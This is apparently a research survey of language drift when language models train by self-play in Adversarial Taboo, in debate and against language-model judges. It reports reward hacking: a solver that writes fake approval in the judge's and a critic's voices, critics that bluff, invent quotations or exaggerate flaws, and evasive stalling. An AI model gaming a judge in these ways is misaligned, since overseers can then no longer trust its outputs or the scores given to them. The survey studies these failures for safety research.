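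Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) paid more attention to human readers in *CoopReflect*, because they wanted self-driving cars to communicate with human drivers as well as with each other. After a crash or a traffic jam in simulation, the agents discussed what had gone wrong and added the lessons to their prompts. *CoopReflect* reports that this produced messages that were easier to understand than those from existing methods. But the researchers restricted messages to natural language and did not update the model's weights during this learning, so the result does not show that messages would stay in English if the model were trained on reward.

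Some 2026 systems replace much of the text with internal vectors. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange vectors and short written conclusions, using 72 tokens per question compared with 505 for a text-only version trained on the same data. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods of this kind and notes that people cannot read the vectors, so that part of the conversation has no readable language that could drift.

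## Does language survive self-play in adversarial word games?

Published dialogues from adversarial word games remain in readable English after self-play, and the trained models also beat opponents they did not train against. However, some of their questions become repetitive, and the researchers measured little about the messages beyond length and similarity. Two opponents have little reason to develop a private code, but either can still learn to stall, repeat itself or change the subject.

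### How Adversarial Taboo works

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adversarial Taboo, a game in which an attacker receives a secret word and tries to make a defender say it in conversation. The defender tries to guess the word without first saying it by accident.

The attacker speaks first, and the players take turns for up to ten rounds. The attacker wins if the defender says the word or a variant of it, such as "bananas" for "banana". The defender can make one formal guess at any time and wins if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the game continues. A defender that has not guessed by the end must do so then. If nobody has won after that, the game is a tie.

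In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the game for an early experiment in training language models by self-play, with a method they called SPAG. In their version, a wrong guess loses the game, the attacker may not say the secret word, and self-play games last at most five rounds.

In one game, the secret word was "credit". The attacker asked what people usually get when they pay by card instead of cash, and the defender said a receipt. The attacker then asked what a good record of repaying debts gives access to. The defender answered "credit cards and loans" and lost. It would have won if it had announced that the word was "credit". The winner scores 1 point and the loser −1, and both score 0 in a tie.

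### How to avoid losing without a conversation

If a program checks replies only for the secret word, a defender's safest reply is an empty one. "Interesting, tell me more" is almost as safe, and so is an unrelated fragment like "Tuesday weather". Under the original rules, a defender that replied this way would at worst tie, and could still guess the word at the end without penalty.

Lists are another loophole. A defender could guess "apple, banana or cherry", and a program that only searched the guess for the secret word would count it as correct. An attacker could ask the defender to name as many fruits as it can, and a defender that did so would probably say the word.

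Ordinary Taboo, in which both players want the word to be guessed, has even easier shortcuts. Yao, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a player who has to elicit "memory" and asks "Long short-term what?" In the adversarial game, a clue this obvious would help the defender guess the word, so the attacker has a reason to be subtle.

To prevent degenerate play, Yao, Zhong and colleagues added two automatic judges. One was a GPT-2 model that rejected any sentence with a perplexity of 35 or more, which should exclude strings of unconnected words. The other was a BERT model that scored each reply's relevance to the previous message and required a score above 0.4, which should exclude off-topic fragments. The researchers also removed some of the most common replies from the relevance judge's positive training examples to make it less likely to accept stock phrases. The defender gets only one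 guess, so it can't try candidates one by one.

These judges let some poor English through. In a game with the secret word "comedy", the defender lost by writing "This has the mentality that comedy movies invented." The players followed strategies the researchers designed and did not learn by self-play, so the sentence is a sign of a weak chatbot and a lenient judge rather than of drift. Yao, Zhong and colleagues called for a more robust judge.

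Fluent evasion is harder to filter out. One defender answered questions with its second-best answer whenever that answer was plausible enough, and combined evidence from several questions before guessing. Against an attacker that approached the target word through related topics, these changes cut the attacker's win rate from 70.8% to 55.7%. The defender's win rate rose only from 26.1% to 28.5%, because most of the attacker's lost wins became ties.

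SPAG used a simpler check that looked for the secret word, its plural and its forms with common verb endings. In one game with the secret word "vaccine", the defender said "vaccination" and went on to win. The program did not test whether messages were fluent or relevant. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares other ways of enforcing the rules in ordinary Taboo, which act at different stages of text generation.

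SPAG's training filter discarded ties, so a defender that stalled until time ran out gained nothing from the game. But if it stalled for several rounds and then guessed correctly, training reinforced all of its messages, including the evasive ones.

### Imitation first, then self-play

Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) and Baichuan-2 (13 billion). Because neither could reliably follow the rules, the researchers first had GPT-4 play both sides of one game for each of 30,000 common words. They then trained the models to imitate the winners' messages, with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.1) for diverging from the original models.

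Self-play then ran for three epochs. In each, a frozen copy of the current model played both attacker and defender, using a list of 50,000 words. The researchers then trained the model on the winning player's messages. Both roles shared the same weights, so they were trained jointly, although the model learned from a fixed batch of games rather than from new ones after every update.

Later messages in a game received more credit because they were more likely to have decided it. Each message received 0.8 times as much credit as the same player's next one. The credits in a won game added up to 1, so a quick win reinforced each message more strongly. The winner's messages would receive about 0.44 and 0.56 in a two-round win, and about 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30 in a five-round win.

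Two further terms in the objective limited how much the model could change. The first, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.2, compared the model with its copy from the start of the current epoch, not with the original model, so it limited change within each epoch but not the total change over three epochs. The second term trained the model on Alpaca, a fixed set of 52,000 instructions with responses. This kept ordinary writing in the training data, though Alpaca does not contain conversations between opponents.

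Filtering for winning messages also protected the model's language. When the researchers included messages with negative scores, training could become unstable and damage the model's general language performance. They do not report how often this happened or show any damaged text, so it is unclear whether the game messages themselves became unreadable.

### Better reasoning scores, little evidence about the dialogue

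Win rates against GPT-4 rose after imitation and again with each epoch of self-play. Cheng and colleagues tested the models on 168 everyday words, and each model played every word once as attacker and once as defender. When they paired models from different epochs, defenders from later epochs were also harder to beat.

GPT-4 had not learned alongside these models, so their success against it suggests that their messages still worked outside self-play. But GPT-4 was a somewhat familiar opponent, because the models had begun by imitating its games. The win rate also counts a tie as half a win, so a player that stalled every game into a tie would score 50%. Cheng and colleagues excluded games in which a player broke the rules, and those games could include some of the worst dialogues.

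The table shows the models' scores on reasoning tests. "Average" is the geometric mean of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training stage | LLaMA-2: average | LLaMA-2: MMLU | Baichuan-2: average | Baichuan-2: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.17 | 45.80 | 54.21 | 59.00 |
| Imitation | 50.22 | 46.15 | 55.45 | 58.37 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca only | 51.20 | 46.50 | 55.80 | 57.45 |
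| Self-play, epoch 1 | 51.69 | 47.01 | 56.09 | 57.93 |
| Self-play, epoch 2 | 52.19 | 47.28 | 56.52 | 57.99 |
| Self-play, epoch 3 | 52.58 | 47.11 | 56.75 | 57.75 |

The averages rose at every stage, but the Alpaca data could account for much of the first self-play gain. For LLaMA-2, training on Alpaca alone after imitation added 0.98 points, while an epoch of self-play with Alpaca added 1.47. For Baichuan-2, the gains were 0.35 and 0.64. Isolating the effect of self-play in the later epochs would require a control trained on the same amount of Alpaca data.

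These scores don't measure whether the game dialogue stayed natural. All but one of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can score higher by giving the right option a higher probability without writing any better. Even Mutual, a test about conversations, only requires the model to choose an answer.

Cheng and colleagues reported only two statistics on the game messages, the number of rounds and the average message length, and both fell during training. The extra reward for quick wins may explain the shorter games, but it doesn't directly explain the shorter messages, because the reward doesn't depend on message length. They did not report perplexity, variety of wording or human ratings for the dialogue. They also said they had not sufficiently studied whether the models learned to cheat or bluff.

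In one sample game after the third epoch, a LLaMA-2 attacker with the secret word "ray" asked about the sun and then posed nearly the same question three times. The final version was grammatical but circular, asking which part of the light seen on Earth the defender associated with the light seen on Earth. The defender guessed "rays" and won, so the repetition did not help the attacker.

Evasion was already present before self-play. In a game with the secret word "panda", a defender trained only by imitation twice replied by asking for another clue. The attacker gave one each time, and the defender then guessed the word. In the printed self-play games, defenders usually answered the questions. But two games from each stage are too few to tell whether evasion became less common or repetition more common.

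### When one outcome dominates

Evasion can also stop learning. If every game ends in a tie, every message gets the same score, so training can't favor one over another. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Don't Say It and two bargaining games. In Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and tries to make the other say it. Guessing earns no reward, and the game is a draw after 20 turns.

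The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by self-play, updating both roles and using no KL penalty. They measured the variety of outcomes with match entropy:

H = −(1/log 3) · Σ p log p

Here p is the share of games with a given outcome, and the sum covers wins, losses and draws. H is 1 if the three outcomes are equally common and 0 if every game ends the same way. With 98% draws, 1% wins and 1% losses, H is about 0.10. The researchers found that H fell quickly under ordinary self-play and stayed near zero, and they attribute this to models settling into similar behaviour.

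Their method, DEPT, detects such a stall and makes the usual outcome less rewarding. It keeps two running averages of each role's reward, one that responds quickly to recent games and one that responds slowly. If the averages are close together and H is low, the method intervenes with strength

λ = (1 − tanh|b_fast − b_slow|) · √(1 − H)

where b_fast and b_slow are the two averages. Suppose both averages are 0 and H is 0.10, which makes λ about 0.95. Without intervention, a draw has a reward of 0 and an expected reward of 0, so training ignores it. DEPT replaces the expected reward with a mixture of the slow average and a past extreme of the fast one. It uses the highest past value for the dominant outcome and the lowest for the others. If those values are 0.4 and −0.4, a draw now scores −0.38, a win +1.38 and a loss −0.62. The many draws therefore push the model away from what it was doing,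 and a rare win counts for more.

The table gives percentage win rates in Don't Say It. The standard results are averages against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models, none of which took part in training. The harder version uses secret words from the whole English vocabulary and allows only ten turns. GRPO, MARS and SPIRAL are other self-play methods that the researchers ran for comparison.

| Method | 4B: standard | 4B: harder | 8B: standard | 8B: harder |
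|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| SPAG | 26.2 | 7.0 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| GRPO | 42.0 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 10.0 |
| MARS | 40.9 | 12.1 | 40.6 | 8.3 |
| SPIRAL | 45.9 | 18.0 | 37.9 | 18.9 |
| DEPT | 56.7 | 22.9 | 54.6 | 19.3 |

Every method raised the win rate against unfamiliar models, which would be surprising if self-play had made the messages meaningless to outsiders. Draws do not count, so a model could not improve its score by stalling.

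A win is still weak evidence that the winner wrote clear clues, because an opponent may say a common word by chance. In the study by Yao, Zhong and colleagues, one attacker could only select old Reddit posts whose original replies had contained the secret word. People who knew the rules still said the word in 46% of 50 games. A useful control for Don't Say It would replace the trained model's messages with unrelated small talk and count how often the opponent says the word.

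Wang, Luo and colleagues compared the models' messages using a program that scores how similar they are in meaning. On average across the three games, messages from models trained with DEPT were less alike than those from models trained with the other methods. This suggests that preventing a stall also reduces repetition. But random text could also score well on this test, so this result doesn't show that the more varied messages were easier to read.

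One printed turn shows that readable English can still be poor conversation. The opponent asked when they should start planning the next project. The trained model, whose secret word was "comb", replied that it wanted to treat its hair better and asked, "Do you have any tips for keeping it healthy?" The reply ignores the question, and a relevance judge like the one in the original Adversarial Taboo might have rejected it.

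Other studies of self-play in games also focus on preserving the learning signal. *SPIRAL* (2025) keeps a separate average reward for each role, which Wang, Luo and colleagues describe as a way to stop the model's reasoning from collapsing. That reasoning is separate from the messages sent to the opponent, so keeping it stable would not guarantee natural dialogue.

Badly matched opponents can also make play repetitive. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen2 model play six board, card and dice games. The model produced fewer distinct moves against very weak or very strong programs, because the better player kept winning with fixed strategies. Self-play gave the best balance of good and bad moves to learn from. If the same holds for conversation, a defender that becomes much stronger than the attacker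 could narrow the range of dialogues both learn from.

### A collapse in cooperation but not in Taboo

A direct comparison of cooperative and competitive self-play seems to favour competition. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on Adversarial Taboo and on a cooperative game in which a speaker reveals an object's features one at a time and a listener tries to identify the object in as few turns as possible. Training combined supervised examples, self-play and a KL penalty.

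When the researchers used GRPO on the cooperative game, the models' token probabilities often collapsed, and the researchers could not evaluate the results meaningfully. This did not happen in Taboo. They suspect the difference is due to the form of the reward. Taboo gives 1, 0 or −1 for the result, while the cooperative game gives a smaller reward for a slower success.

Suppose four cooperative conversations all identify the object, but three earn 1 point and the slowest earns 0.25. The average is about 0.81, so GRPO gives the slow conversation a score of about −1.73. Training then makes all of its messages less likely, even though they led to the right answer. Because GRPO samples only a few dialogues from a huge range of possible ones, such penalties could damage useful language.

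The comparison therefore doesn't show that competition itself protected the messages. One test would be to give the cooperative game a simple reward for success or failure and check whether the collapse still occurs. Samples of the collapsed text would also help, since a model that repeats one ordinary sentence has a different problem from one that writes random tokens.

### Why opponents have little use for a private code

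A private code lasts only if both sides benefit from it, and in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an attacker discovers that the nonsense word "zib" makes the defender say "banana". The attacker wins and learns to use "zib" again, but the defender has a reason to stop responding to it. If the defender instead infers from "zib" that the secret word is "banana", the defender wins and the attacker has a reason to stop using it.

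Ordinary English doesn't depend on such cooperation, because both players already know it. The attacker can use words' usual associations to steer the conversation, and the defender needs to understand those associations to guess the secret. The wins against GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 fit this argument.

The argument is weaker when training does not punish the loser. SPAG discarded losing messages, so a defender that fell for "zib" would not learn directly from its mistake. The attacker could keep using the trick until the defender happened to learn a better response from games it won. This would be a one-sided exploit rather than a shared code, and it would probably fail against another model. SPAG's rising win rate against GPT-4 suggests its attackers did not depend mainly on such tricks.

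In Deal or No Deal, the two copies of GPT-3.5 also filled in the form the reversed way under a strictly competitive reward. Neither copy could earn a positive score unless the two submissions matched, so even as opponents they both benefited from following the same convention. Adversarial Taboo does not require players to coordinate in order to score.

The zero-sum argument also does not rule out repetition or evasion, which work without any shared meaning. A defender can ask for another hint whether or not the attacker benefits from the request. An attacker has a reason to be vague, since a clear clue may reveal the secret. Competition can therefore make messages less informative without changing what their words mean.

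People could test how far the language has drifted by playing against the trained models. *GameArena* (Hu, Li et al., 2024) had people play a similar version of Taboo against models that had not been trained on the game, and used a keyword check to catch slips and rule violations. Repeating this with models from before and after self-play would show whether people still found the conversation natural. The players could also mark questions that were circular, off-topic or impossible to understand.

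The case against private codes is weakest in team games, where players have both teammates and opponents. In Undercover, most players receive one word and a hidden minority receive a related one, such as "bicycle" and "motorcycle". Everyone gives clues and then votes on whom to eliminate. *CoMet* (2025) tested agents, mainly using GPT-4o, in games with three ordinary players and two undercover ones. It describes the game's communication as focused on concealment and encrypted conversation. Both undercover players would gain from a signal that the other three could not read, and training them together could reinforce it.

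Concealment alone may be less useful. *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (2025) used prompts, without training, to guide a single spy in a similar game. The prompts could make the other players more likely to vote for the wrong person, but they did not significantly raise the spy's win rate. The spy had no teammate to read a code, unlike the crewmates in Among Us, who learned to recognise one another by their silence.

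## What happens to the language of debaters trained by self-play?

Models that learn to debate against copies of themselves still write readable English, but they pick up habits that sway the judge. In the most detailed experiment, a solver trained without an opponent learned to fill its solutions with invented approval from the judge. Training it against a critic prevented this, but the critic learned to exaggerate and bluff. Researchers have mostly measured verdicts and accuracy, so the evidence about wording comes largely from their descriptions and a few printed transcripts.

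### How debate training works

In debate training, two copies of a model argue before a judge, and the verdict determines their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for supervising models whose answers are hard to check. They hoped that a judge who could not find a mistake alone would recognise it when an opponent pointed it out. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, the models instead talked until they agreed or voted, with no judge to persuade.

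One debater's gain is the other's loss. If one debater gets six of the judge's eight votes, it earns 0.75 and its opponent earns 0.25. The judge's weights are usually frozen.

Opposing debaters have little use for a private code, for the same reason as the players in Adversarial Taboo. But a debater only has to convince the judge, so its language can drift towards whatever persuades the judge. A strange phrase works only if the judge already responds to it, as with any frozen partner.

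For example, suppose a judge is more likely to believe a critic who calls a mistake "fatal". The critic will learn to call every mistake fatal, including trivial ones. This would be pragmatic drift, because a person could still understand each sentence but could no longer tell from the word "fatal" which mistakes were serious.

### A stock phrase for wrong answers

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on long reading passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model wrote an argument for each one without access to the opposing argument. The judge, another language model, received only the two arguments, not the passage. Software had marked whether each quotation in the arguments came from the passage. Each argument's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

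In reply to a reader's question, Radhakrishnan said that the debaters had not begun to write in ways people could not understand. The amount of quoted text also stayed roughly constant during training. In early experiments, however, the debater learned a stock opening for defending wrong answers. It conceded that the right answer might appear correct "at first glance", then claimed that, on a closer look, the passage better supported the other answer.

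The phrase normally suggests that a writer has weighed both answers. If a debater always uses it to defend the wrong one, it becomes a sign that the answer is wrong. A judge can learn this if it trains on the correct answers, but not if it is frozen. Radhakrishnan found that the stock phrase stopped being a problem once the judge trained alongside the debater. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

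Training the judge may therefore correct some drift, because a phrase that accompanies wrong answers soon stops persuading the judge. However, this training requires questions with known answers, and debate would be most useful for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Debaters that quoted more

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used harder QuALITY questions and a debater based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave two speeches and saw its opponent's first speech before writing its second. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts and then frozen.

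Training began with imitation of speeches by people and GPT-4. The researchers then applied a variant of DPO to pairs of alternative versions of a speech. They played out the debate from each version and averaged the judge's confidence in that side. Ordinary DPO uses only which version did better, but they also used how much better it did, with a target preference of

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ · (c₁ − c₂)))

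Here c₁ and c₂ are the judge's confidence after each version, and γ was 7. If c₁ is 0.70 and c₂ is 0.40, P is 0.89, so the model learns to clearly prefer the first version. If they are 0.52 and 0.50, P is only 0.53. A phrase that barely affects the judge therefore gets little reinforcement.

The model's win rate against the average version of itself from training rose from 31% after imitation to 67% at the end of training. The judge also became about 4 percentage points more accurate, although no one rewarded the debaters for helping it.

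The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Training made the consultant more persuasive, raising its success rate from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. Across all saved versions, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants' speeches for opposite answers side by side, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing both cases.

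The two kinds of training had opposite effects on quotation. The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the model trained only by imitation. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this trend was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first.

The researchers also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with. Still, both judges came from the GPT-4 family, so a habit that persuades both might not persuade a person.

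Arnesen and colleagues chose two questions at random and printed debates on them from several stages of training. The transcripts suggest that the extra quotations did not always add evidence. On a question about what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, debaters trained only by imitation repeated nearly identical sentences until their speeches broke off. After DPO, they quoted long passages, some of them irrelevant. For example, one speech ended with a passage about the man kicking a broken lift door.

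The trained debater also placed the remark "Debater B's quote is not found in the text" after genuine quotations in its own opening speech, before it had seen anything by Debater B. The judge's instructions said that quotations missing from the story would be marked as invalid, and the remark resembles such a warning. Using an ordinary English sentence in the wrong place is a sign of pragmatic drift, though one debate can't show how common such remarks were.

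Arnesen and colleagues do not report speech lengths. Speeches from all stages break off mid-sentence, apparently because of a fixed limit, so the transcripts cannot show whether training would have made them longer.

### A solver that wrote the judge's approval

Much larger changes appeared when researchers trained a stronger model for longer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the AIME, a mathematics competition. The judge was a frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

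In the baseline, which had no critic, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of eight judge votes in the solver's favour. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

They defined reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which they measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

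MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. If the solver then becomes more persuasive without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.93, but the MCC falls to 0.33.

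The baseline followed this pattern. The correlation fell steadily while the reward rose, though Kenton and colleagues plotted it without stating its values. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The solver also began to use authoritative language, rely on shortcuts and declare problems flawed. Above all, it wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic called Bob, who took no part in the baseline. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

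One printed solution concerned a boss who puts numbered letters on a pile for a secretary, who always types the top one. The solver gave 128 as the number of possible typing orders after lunch because it assumed that the last letter would always be typed first after lunch. The correct number is 704, since that letter might already have been typed before lunch or might arrive after the secretary had typed some of the others. The solution then added a comment in Bob's name, "Bob can't find flaws", followed by praise in the judge's voice. It ended in fragments about earning a reward, and the judge accepted the answer.

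This is language drift in a capable pretrained model. A label such as "Judge:" normally shows who is speaking, but here it introduced the solver's own words, which is pragmatic drift. The trailing fragments look like structural drift. A person could still read most of the solution and would probably notice that something was wrong, but the judge did not detect the problem, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language.

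The drift did not require joint training, since only the solver was being trained. The judge already favored this style, and the solver learned to use it. Such a style can also spread easily across problems. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new ones when the judge was a language model than when a program checked the answers. They suggest that a judge's mistakes may be similar across problems, while the mathematics differs. A phrase that raises the judge's score in geometry may raise it just as much in algebra.

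### What changed when a critic joined

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued against it. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Each role's reasoning was hidden from the judge and the opponent. For each problem, the researchers sampled several versions of either the solution or the critique. About half of each batch trained the model as the solver, and the other half trained it as the critic.

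At first, the researchers did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, adds that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If nearly every solution loses, the solver gets little feedback about which ones were right.

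The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess. This stabilised training. The judge's correlation with the truth persisted for much longer than in the baseline, and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak.

A solver rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and this ceiling:

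(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The two-point difference is modest and comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. The lasting peak matters more in practice, because without known answers a developer could not tell when the baseline had started to get worse and training should stop.

Unlike the baseline, the solver did not use impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the judge's performance held up, though the obvious explanation is that a critic could expose an invented endorsement.

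Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about details like whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of its prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The reward overrode this instruction, and critics with that prompt ended up behaving like those told to argue against the solver.

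Once a critic objects to everything, its objections carry less information. Suppose 25 of 100 solutions are wrong. If a critic objects to those 25 and to 15 correct ones, a solution it objects to has a 62.5% chance of being wrong. If it objects to all 100, that chance falls to 25%, the same as with no critique.

Two printed critiques illustrate this. In one, the critic showed that a solution relied on an impossible value. In the other, it attacked a correct solution for mishandling a special case. Both claimed to have found "the single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the critic's prompt. The judge accepted the first critique and rejected the second after working through the algebra. Counting how often the phrase appears in critiques of correct and incorrect solutions could show whether critics use it regardless of whether the solution is wrong.

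Whether this counts as drift depends partly on whether the reader knows the critic's role. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Readers who know this can discount the critic's confidence, as they would a lawyer's, and the judge's prompt included a warning to this effect. Someone who saw only the critique might take it as an honest report.

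### A critic that fooled its judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, which trained Qwen3 debaters with 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems. Self-play also made the solver more accurate in that experiment, but the judge became worse at recognising correct solutions because the critic learned to attack them with spurious objections.

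The critic used harsh, emotive language and kept repeating that a solution was inadequate. When it had two turns, it learned to agree with the solver in the first and attack in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. This is a stronger candidate for pragmatic drift than exaggeration alone, because statements of agreement that routinely come before an attack no longer mean agreement. However, the published results come from a single random seed.

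Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems before training, and that the other team weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. The model Kenton's team trained still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the weights.

The difficulty of the problems could matter a lot. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, a critic that reports only real mistakes can win 5 debates, compared with 25 if 75 are correct. So on easy problems, most of the critic's possible reward comes from persuading the judge to reject correct work.

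But the word limits are an equally plausible explanation. The other team allowed each turn up to 768 tokens, several times the length of a 150-word critique. The Gemini critic also dominated the debate when it had no length limit. Running the Qwen3 experiment with a 100-word limit, or the Gemini experiment on easier problems, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does an opponent correct drift?

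The best evidence that an opponent can correct drift comes from a comparison by Arnesen and colleagues. The judge read one speech for each answer, written by either a model trained in debate or a model trained as a consultant. Neither model could reply to the other side, so the format was identical. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant.

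The debaters had therefore learned to write more useful arguments because a competing argument was present during training, not because of their rebuttals. The judge was just as accurate after one speech per side as after two, which suggests that it made little use of the rebuttals.

A competing argument may cancel a trick's effect on the verdict without removing the trick from the language. Suppose bold type raises the judge's confidence in a speech by 10 percentage points. If both debaters use it, neither gains an advantage, but a debater that stops using it loses 10 points, so both have a reason to continue. Their style can therefore drift a long way without changing the judge's accuracy.

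This cancellation works best when both sides can use the same tricks. In the mathematics debates, the solver wrote first, so the critic could adapt its attack to the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton believe this gave the critic a clear advantage. They report that the critic used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw.

The style became worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations against the critic.

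Yet with the weaker judge, the solver was most accurate when it could reply to the critic and least accurate with no critic. The judge's correlation with the truth followed the same order. The debate could therefore give the solver better training while making the later turns less pleasant to read and less honest. A judge that is too weak may still gain nothing from debate. In tests without debate training, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

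It is unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and the researchers concluded that training both sides was essential. But they also cite an experiment that selected the most successful of many sampled arguments instead of training the debaters. Having a critic improved accuracy there, but optimising the critic added little. If a frozen critic were good enough, developers could avoid teaching a model to bluff.

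An honest critic may also struggle to earn a reward. Kenton and colleagues trained two further critics on frozen solutions, using the correct answers. One learned to classify solutions as right or wrong with reasonable accuracy. The other was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Pressure to persuade can favour deception even without changes to a model's weights. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debaters' prompts over 20 generations in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, and deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations of one run.

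Brown-Cohen and Kenton are mostly unconcerned about what the critic writes, because they would use only the solver's first answer in deployment. That makes sense if the two styles stay separate, but the same weights produced both, and the researchers say the roles may interfere with each other's learning. Their experiments covered only mathematics, so they do not show whether the critic's bluffing would carry over to ordinary conversation. Giving the critic its own weights would reduce this risk but double the memory needed.

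### What word limits cost

A short critique can name a mistake without proving it. In the critique about an impossible value, the critic wrote that an equation had only one real root when the solution needed three positive ones. This was true, but the critic did not explain why. The judge checked the claim in an evaluation of well over a thousand words. A judge restricted to 50 words could not have done this, which may be why bluffs worked so well on the weaker judge.

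The word limit was not the only cause, because the critique had room for another sentence. But Kenton and colleagues regard the limit as a real drawback, since a subtle mistake in a long solution may take more than 150 words to explain. A critic that can't explain such a mistake within the limit may get more reward by attacking something simpler.

They did not measure how much clarity was lost. Peak accuracy was similar with all three word limits, so raising the limit from 50 to 150 words brought no obvious benefit. The main reported difference was in tone. With 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used more emphasis and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. A useful test of clarity would be to show people critiques from each run and ask them to find the alleged mistake and judge whether it is real.

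Strict limits on writing do not prevent reward hacking by themselves. In a version without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the solver to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. They expected this to make the judge's work easier, but accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Word limits also target only one of the critic's tricks, since a critic limited to 100 words can still write them all in capitals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest trying different debate formats or new rules in the judge's prompt, though the existing instruction to ignore persuasive language did not stop the hacking. Removing bold type and capitals before the judge reads a critique would reduce the emphasis without removing any words.

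## Do agents drift towards the style that a language-model judge rewards?

Agents trained on a language model's score often drift towards the style it rewards. Their messages tend to become longer, more flattering or more alike, though they remain readable. This can happen even when only one speaker is learning. Using stronger judges, adding more of them or retraining them has not reliably prevented the drift.

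Researchers use language-model judges for role-play, persuasion, counselling and customer service because they can't use a simple rule to check whether a reply was kind or convincing. The judge may be a general language model with written instructions, or a reward model trained to predict people's preferences.

### From a small preference to a habit

If a judge always prefers a certain style, every conversation pushes training towards that style. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher scores to replies that open with a compliment, and 2% of a model's replies initially do. If each update raises the odds of a compliment by 5%, then after 100 updates the odds are about 131 times their initial value, and 73% of replies open with a compliment.

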